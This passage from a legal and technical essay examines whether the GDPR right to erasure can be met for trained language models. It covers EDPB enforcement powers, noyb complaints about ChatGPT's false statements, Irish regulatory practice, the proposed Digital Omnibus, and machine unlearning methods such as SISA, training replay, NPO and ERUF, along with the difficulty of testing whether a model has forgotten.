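Within weeks of the draft, the National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) argued that the Board admits certain limits and then writes rules that ignore them. Developers who crawl the web without set criteria cannot know everything they have collected, yet the Board asks them to define and filter it in advance. The article also objects to counting output filters in a developer's favour when weighing its interests against other people's. It argues that a filter does not reduce the intrusion, because the data remain in the parameters, so the test ends up measuring the developer's effort. It also questions the use of *GC and Others*, arguing that the Court could be flexible with search engines because they can undo the harm to one person on request and anyone can check that the link has gone, while a trained model offers nothing comparable.

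The last objection is the most persuasive. A filter may work on the questions a tester tries and fail on the next one. But the claim that filters do not reduce the intrusion goes too far. In *Google Spain* the harm came largely from what users saw when they searched for a name. If people can reach a chatbot only through the company's website, an effective filter prevents much of the same harm. A filter does far less for a model with published parameters, which anyone can run without it. The draft does not adjust its measures to this difference.

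### What regulators can order

Under EDPB Opinion 28/2024, an authority that finds that a developer trained a model unlawfully can impose a fine, temporarily restrict the processing or order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If that is not possible, it can order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model or both. It does not need a request from anyone affected. The order must be proportionate, and the EDPB tells authorities to consider the risks to people, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. They can also consider whether retraining would correct the problem. Feasibility is therefore relevant at the enforcement stage, although it is not among the exceptions in Article 17(3). On these criteria, an order to destroy a large model would be hard to justify over one debt notice, but easier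 to justify over systematic scraping of medical forums.

Unlawful training can also cause problems for companies that deploy the model, so they should check where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. If the developer has genuinely made the model anonymous, the breach does not affect the model's later use, although the regulator can still act against the developer for the training. This gives developers another reason to claim that their models are anonymous.

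### Complaints about invented facts

Some of the best-known complaints concern false statements generated by ChatGPT. The privacy organisation noyb complained about OpenAI in April 2024 because ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and could not block it without also blocking other information about the person. In March 2025, noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority after ChatGPT falsely stated that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children and gone to prison. The story included his full name and details resembling his real life. Jansen reported in October 2026, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, that the complaint was now with Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

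Jansen argues that an invented statement about a person is personal data if it appears factual, but not if it appears fictional. The chatbot's story about the Norwegian man would qualify on this test. In such a case the developer has no passage in the training data to remove, so the man instead needs the chatbot to stop repeating the story.

Delisting is a poor guide here too. In *TU and RE v Google*, the Court required people to show that the information behind a link was manifestly inaccurate, but the search engine was linking to other people's claims. When a chatbot invents a crime, there is no other publisher to pursue. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, a model's outputs must comply with the GDPR's accuracy principle if the developer expects them to include personal data, which puts more of the burden on the developer.

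### The Irish regulator's approach

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead EU regulator for many large technology companies because their European headquarters are there. In September 2026 it reported that it had dealt with companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, over about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025 (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Most of these engagements ended in recommendations. The full report, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), describes this supervision as voluntary and distinct from formal inquiries. Its observations on AI include a section on the right to object but none on erasure. Transparency was the most prominent problem, and *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026) put its share at 72% of the supervisors' decisions.

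In the commission's most concrete recent result, several companies that had planned to train models on private messages their AI agents could read promised, before any training took place, not to do so. The commission announced this in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December. Intervening this early avoids having to remove data from parameters, but it cannot help people whose data are already in a model.

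### The Digital Omnibus

EU lawmakers may soon amend the GDPR. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws proposed in November 2025, would add an article on legitimate interests as a legal basis for developing and operating AI. The Commission says the package would simplify the rules while keeping a high level of protection. Ireland's data protection regulator also described the proposals as simplification in the *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026) and stressed that innovation and regulation can coexist.

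Opponents say the proposal would transfer rights to technology companies. On 21 September 2026, noyb published a leaked draft in its article *AI*. The draft came from the Irish government, which was chairing negotiations between the member states' governments in the Council. According to noyb, it would presume that a company's interest in using personal data "in the context of AI" outweighs people's rights, even for decades-old data and people who have never been its customers. Schrems called this "digital expropriation". Noyb also reported that Germany and many other governments supported the approach. The proposal was still before the Council in September, and it cannot become law without the European Parliament's agreement.

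Developers already rely on legitimate interests, and the EDPB accepts that they sometimes can, so that part of the change is smaller than noyb suggests. A presumption in their favour would matter more, because Ana would find it harder to argue that the company had used her data unlawfully from the start. But the Commission's original text would also give her an unconditional right to object, without having to explain her particular situation. It would require the developer to remove special categories of data left in a dataset or model. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer could lawfully suppress the data instead, by keeping them from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties.

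## Can machine unlearning remove a person from a model?

To remove the debt notice from its model, and not only from the chatbot's answers, the company in Ana's case would have to retrain the model or use machine unlearning. Computer scientists have worked on unlearning for about a decade, and many present it as a way to comply with European data protection law. For large language models, only the methods that repeat some or all of the training guarantee removal. Methods that need less computation mostly make a model less likely to mention the person.

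### How unlearning papers read the law

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) counted 790 papers on unlearning posted to a large preprint server between 2016 and early December 2024, of which 106 mentioned the GDPR or the right to be forgotten in the abstract. Papers often give the legal duty one sentence in the introduction and treat it as settled. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026), for example, states that the right to be forgotten obliges model providers to "honour a user's request to delete their data" and then turns to the cost of retraining.

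Some papers get the law wrong. In a review of the field, Zhang, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) wrote that a search engine that receives a request under Article 17 "shall immediately execute and is not allowed to refuse". But Article 17(3) lists grounds for refusing, and Google refuses to delist nearly half of the addresses it decides on. They also wrote that the right requires developers to retrain from scratch, but the EDPB has never said that every request requires this. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) understated the duty by describing the GDPR as requiring "reasonable steps" to achieve erasure. That phrase comes from Article 17(2), where it applies to the duty to inform other controllers.

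Bogen and colleagues note that unlearning researchers commonly read Article 17 as covering trained models as well as training data, but they call this reading "still very much up for debate". They think erasing a whole model because of one person's request would probably be an extreme interpretation.

Fosch Villaronga, Kieseberg and Li (2018) argued in *Humans Forget, Machines Remember* that the law's idea of forgetting comes from the human mind and does not carry over to machine learning. They noted that the GDPR never defines "erasure", and concluded that it may be impossible to fulfil the aims of the right to be forgotten in AI systems. This goes too far for a trained model, because a developer can always discard the model and train another without the person's data, and the obstacle is the cost of doing so.

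### Retraining, in whole or in part

Researchers judge other unlearning methods against retraining from scratch without the person's data, because text that never enters training cannot affect the parameters. A developer can spread the cost by collecting many requests and retraining once, but people then have to wait. The developer also has to find the right documents. A search for a person's name may miss a page that gives only their initials and address.

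Bourtoule and colleagues designed a method, SISA, that repeats only part of the training when a document is deleted. It divides the training data into parts called shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions into one answer, for instance by majority vote. Each document is in only one shard, so deleting it means retraining only one model. SISA also feeds each shard to its model in slices and saves the parameters before every new slice, so retraining can start from the last version saved before the document was used in training.

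They tested the method on classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, it handled eight deletion requests on a dataset of purchases 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder task that involves recognizing images, it was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced that drop to about two points.

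A request about a person can be much more expensive than a request about one record. Suppose that $m$ documents name her and that the developer has placed each at random in one of $S$ shards. A given shard contains none of them with probability $(1-1/S)^m$, so the expected number of shards to retrain is

$$S\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^{m}\right)$$

With 20 shards, deleting one document means retraining one shard, which takes 5% of the computation of full retraining. Deleting 30 documents affects 15.7 shards on average, or about 79%. Deleting 60 affects about 95%, which fits the finding of Bourtoule and colleagues that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than three requests per shard. The developer could put everything about one person in the same shard, but would have to know in advance who each page is about, and a page about two people can go in only one shard.

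Sharding is also poorly suited to language models. Each of the 20 models would learn from only a twentieth of the text, and every answer would require running all of them. A developer also cannot apply the method to a model already trained in the usual way.

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) proposes a method that uses a single model. The developer logs the order of the training examples, the random seeds and the learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment. They also save copies of the model during training. To delete examples, the developer returns to the last copy saved before the first of them was used and repeats the training from there, with a blank in place of each deleted example.

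In a test on Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, the replay omitted a random 5% of the examples. All 2.78 billion parameters matched those of a separate reference run. But the replay took 3,136 seconds, almost as long as the original run's 3,183, because one of the deleted examples appeared near the start of training. If $m$ deleted examples are scattered at random, the expected share of training to repeat is about $m/(m+1)$, even when the developer has a saved copy of the model from just before the first one. The table compares this with sharding, without counting the savings from slices.

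| Documents naming the person | Sharding (20 shards) | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 10 | 40% | 91% |
| 30 | 79% | 97% |
| 60 | 95% | 98% |

Replay therefore works best for a few documents used late in training. The experiments covered only further training of existing models, each on a single graphics processor. The method needs a log kept from the start of training, so it does not work for a chatbot whose developer kept none. The log also keeps an identifier for each deleted example. Abdullah X warns that this may conflict with a deletion policy if the identifier reveals who the person is.

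### Approximate unlearning

A developer that cannot afford an exact result needs a measure of how close is close enough. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set out the usual definition. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the part to forget and $R$ the rest. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the documents, so the same data can produce many different models. The definition therefore compares probability distributions. $\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$ is the distribution of models that retraining on $R$ could produce, and $\mathcal{L}(\Theta')$ is the distribution of models that the unlearning method could produce. Unlearning is exact if the two are equal, and approximate if

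$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big)\le\tau$$

for some chosen measure of distance and tolerance $\tau$. A common version borrows from differential privacy. It requires, for every set $A$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\Theta'\in A]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\Theta_R\in A]+\delta$$

and the same with $\Theta'$ and $\Theta_R$ exchanged. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is zero, no outcome is more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. Someone who inspected the model could hardly tell whether the company had unlearned Ana's notice or had never used it.

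Researchers have proved guarantees of this kind, but nearly all of them apply to classifiers and similar models and rely on assumptions that practical systems do not always meet. Bogen and colleagues say these methods do not readily transfer to generative AI. Even if they did, Article 17 does not specify a value for $\tau$, so a regulator would have to decide how much remaining influence counts as erasure.

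### Training a language model to forget

The best-known methods for language models run training in reverse. The simplest, gradient ascent, lowers the probability of the passages to forget. On its own it tends to ruin the model, so developers usually add a term that protects the rest. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of these methods, give a loss that one can write as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim R}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

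Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$. The software adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss. The first term shrinks as text from $F$ becomes less probable, and the second shrinks as text from $R$ becomes more probable. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

The first term has no lower limit, because the logarithm of a probability falls without end as the probability approaches zero. The software can therefore keep damaging the model long after it has stopped producing the text. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) replaces that term with

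$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim F}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning, $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Once the text is much less probable than it was originally, this loss is close to zero and the pressure to change the parameters fades.

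Researchers often compare the methods on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A model is trained on all of them and then has to forget some of them (400 in one version). Because the authors are invented, researchers can be sure that a reference model trained without those questions has no information about the authors they cover. A statistical test then compares the two models' answers. A score near 1 means the test found no difference, and a score near 0 means it found a clear one. In published results on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, gradient ascent scored practically zero, and the model's general usefulness fell from 0.62 to zero. NPO scored 0.29 and kept usefulness at 0.55.

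Researchers disagree about whether such methods remove anything. Ren and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO by their aim, which is removal, but report growing evidence that they work more like suppression. Yoon and colleagues classify both as suppression because they act on the probability of particular outputs. The second classification is more useful for an erasure request because the engineers' intent makes no difference to Ana. Gradient ascent can even make a true statement less probable than it would be in a model retrained without it.

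Other methods change or filter a model's answers without trying to undo its training. Developers train a model to answer "I don't know", or to replace one fact with another. Output filters check the answers and leave the parameters unchanged. Bogen and colleagues remark that methods like these arguably have nothing to do with unlearning, although papers now call them that.

### What removal does not prevent

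Removal is about what has influenced the parameters, and suppression is about what comes out. Bogen and colleagues describe five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods can do:

- suppressing an output does not replace removing the data, which may still be in the parameters;
- removing the data does not guarantee that the output will disappear;
- a model is not the same as its outputs, which also depend on what users put in the prompt;
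- outputs are not the same as what people do with them;
- both removal and suppression can damage things that nobody meant to change.

A retrained model can still produce a deleted fact because models generalise, and retraining leaves out only the documents that someone identified. If one remaining text says that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house, and another says that Susan lives in Philadelphia, a model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia, even if no text says so. A model can also infer someone's health from details in a prompt and what it learned about similar people. In Ana's case, a local history page might give the address of an auctioned flat without naming the owner, while an old directory lists her at that address. A model trained on both could connect her with the debt even though the developer had deleted the notice.

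Whether this matters depends on Ana's complaint. If she objects that the company used the notice, retraining without it meets the objection, even if the model can still guess what it said. Bogen and colleagues make this point about people who never consented to the use of their data. If she objects that the chatbot tells strangers about her debt, she needs suppression, and removal alone may not help. Bogen and colleagues expect judges and regulators to ask for reasonable efforts at both removal and suppression and to tolerate imperfect results. The GDPR contains no such rule, but their prediction resembles the EDPB's approach to enforcement, which takes technical feasibility into account.

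Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim to match a model retrained without a precisely specified set of data, and to use terms such as suppression, editing or refusal for other methods. Loose terminology affects how researchers measure success. Many papers check only whether the model still gives the reference answer, so a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score. A retrained model might score lower because it would sometimes guess partly right. TOFU includes a retrained model for comparison, but several later papers that use TOFU leave it out.

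The stricter vocabulary would make it harder for a company to tell Ana that it had "unlearned" her data when it had only added a refusal. But Article 17 gives her a right over personal data concerning her, not over a list of files. Somebody has to collect that data into a set $F$ before the definition applies. If the set is incomplete, even a perfect method will leave some of her data in the model.

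### Testing whether a model has forgotten

Much of the evidence against unlearning methods that need less computation comes from stress tests. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which facts that a model had supposedly forgotten came back after someone reworded a question or later made small changes to the model. This suggests that the facts had remained in the parameters.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, question some of these tests. They trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on up to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy also rose significantly on other questions from the same set, about people it could not have known. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model pick the right answer. Testers who see a model improve after a little extra training may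 therefore mistake this effect for the return of a hidden memory.

Prompts can cause the same problem. In one published test, the researchers added a specially constructed text to each question. Feng and colleagues estimate that this text could hold about 1,500 bits of information, while the correct answers amounted to about 1,430, so the text itself might have supplied the answers. Results also changed with the format of the questions. Feng and colleagues conclude that current tests can both overstate and understate how well unlearning works.

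This means that a developer cannot yet prove that the methods succeed, and under the EDPB's approach the developer has to supply the evidence.

*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) claims to go beyond suppression, and cites *Google Spain* in connection with erasure requests. Its method, ERUF, runs a model on many questions about a person and records its activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. ERUF compares these with the activations for other people to find a pattern typical of that person. It then weakens the pattern and trains an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, to make the model behave as if the pattern were weak.

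Researchers measured how often the model named the person and how much probability it gave to words associated with them in the first ten steps of an answer. After unlearning, Llama 3.1 8B named the person 1.1% of the time, and the probability of associated words fell to about 5% of its earlier level. Indirect questions, many of which avoided the person's name, still drew out information about them 20% of the time, down from 64%. On the TOFU unlearning benchmark, ERUF scored 0.99 with no loss of usefulness, far better than NPO (negative preference optimization).

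The results varied between models. A smaller Llama model with three billion parameters never named the person, but gave associated words three times as much probability as before. It would have passed a test of its output alone. ERUF also sometimes suppressed information about other musicians when the target was a musician. Mahmood and colleagues say their results do not formally guarantee irreversible deletion.

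ERUF is further from erasure than its results suggest. An adapter of this type normally leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds to them. The tests on real people used public figures such as Taylor Swift and Beyoncé. They didn't include a model retrained without data about those people, so nobody knows how often such a model would have answered correctly. The method also needs a varied collection of questions and facts about each person, which the researchers took from Wikipedia and Wikidata. The company would have to compile a similar collection about Ana to make the model forget her.

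Even if tests showed that a model had unlearned a person's information, the service built around it could still hold that information. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) surveyed research up to 25 August 2026, including work on systems that search documents, remember past conversations and use other software. They found that testing the model is not enough to establish that information has gone from such a system or will not return after updates. Ana's notice might remain in a cache or in a chatbot's stored memory of an earlier conversation.
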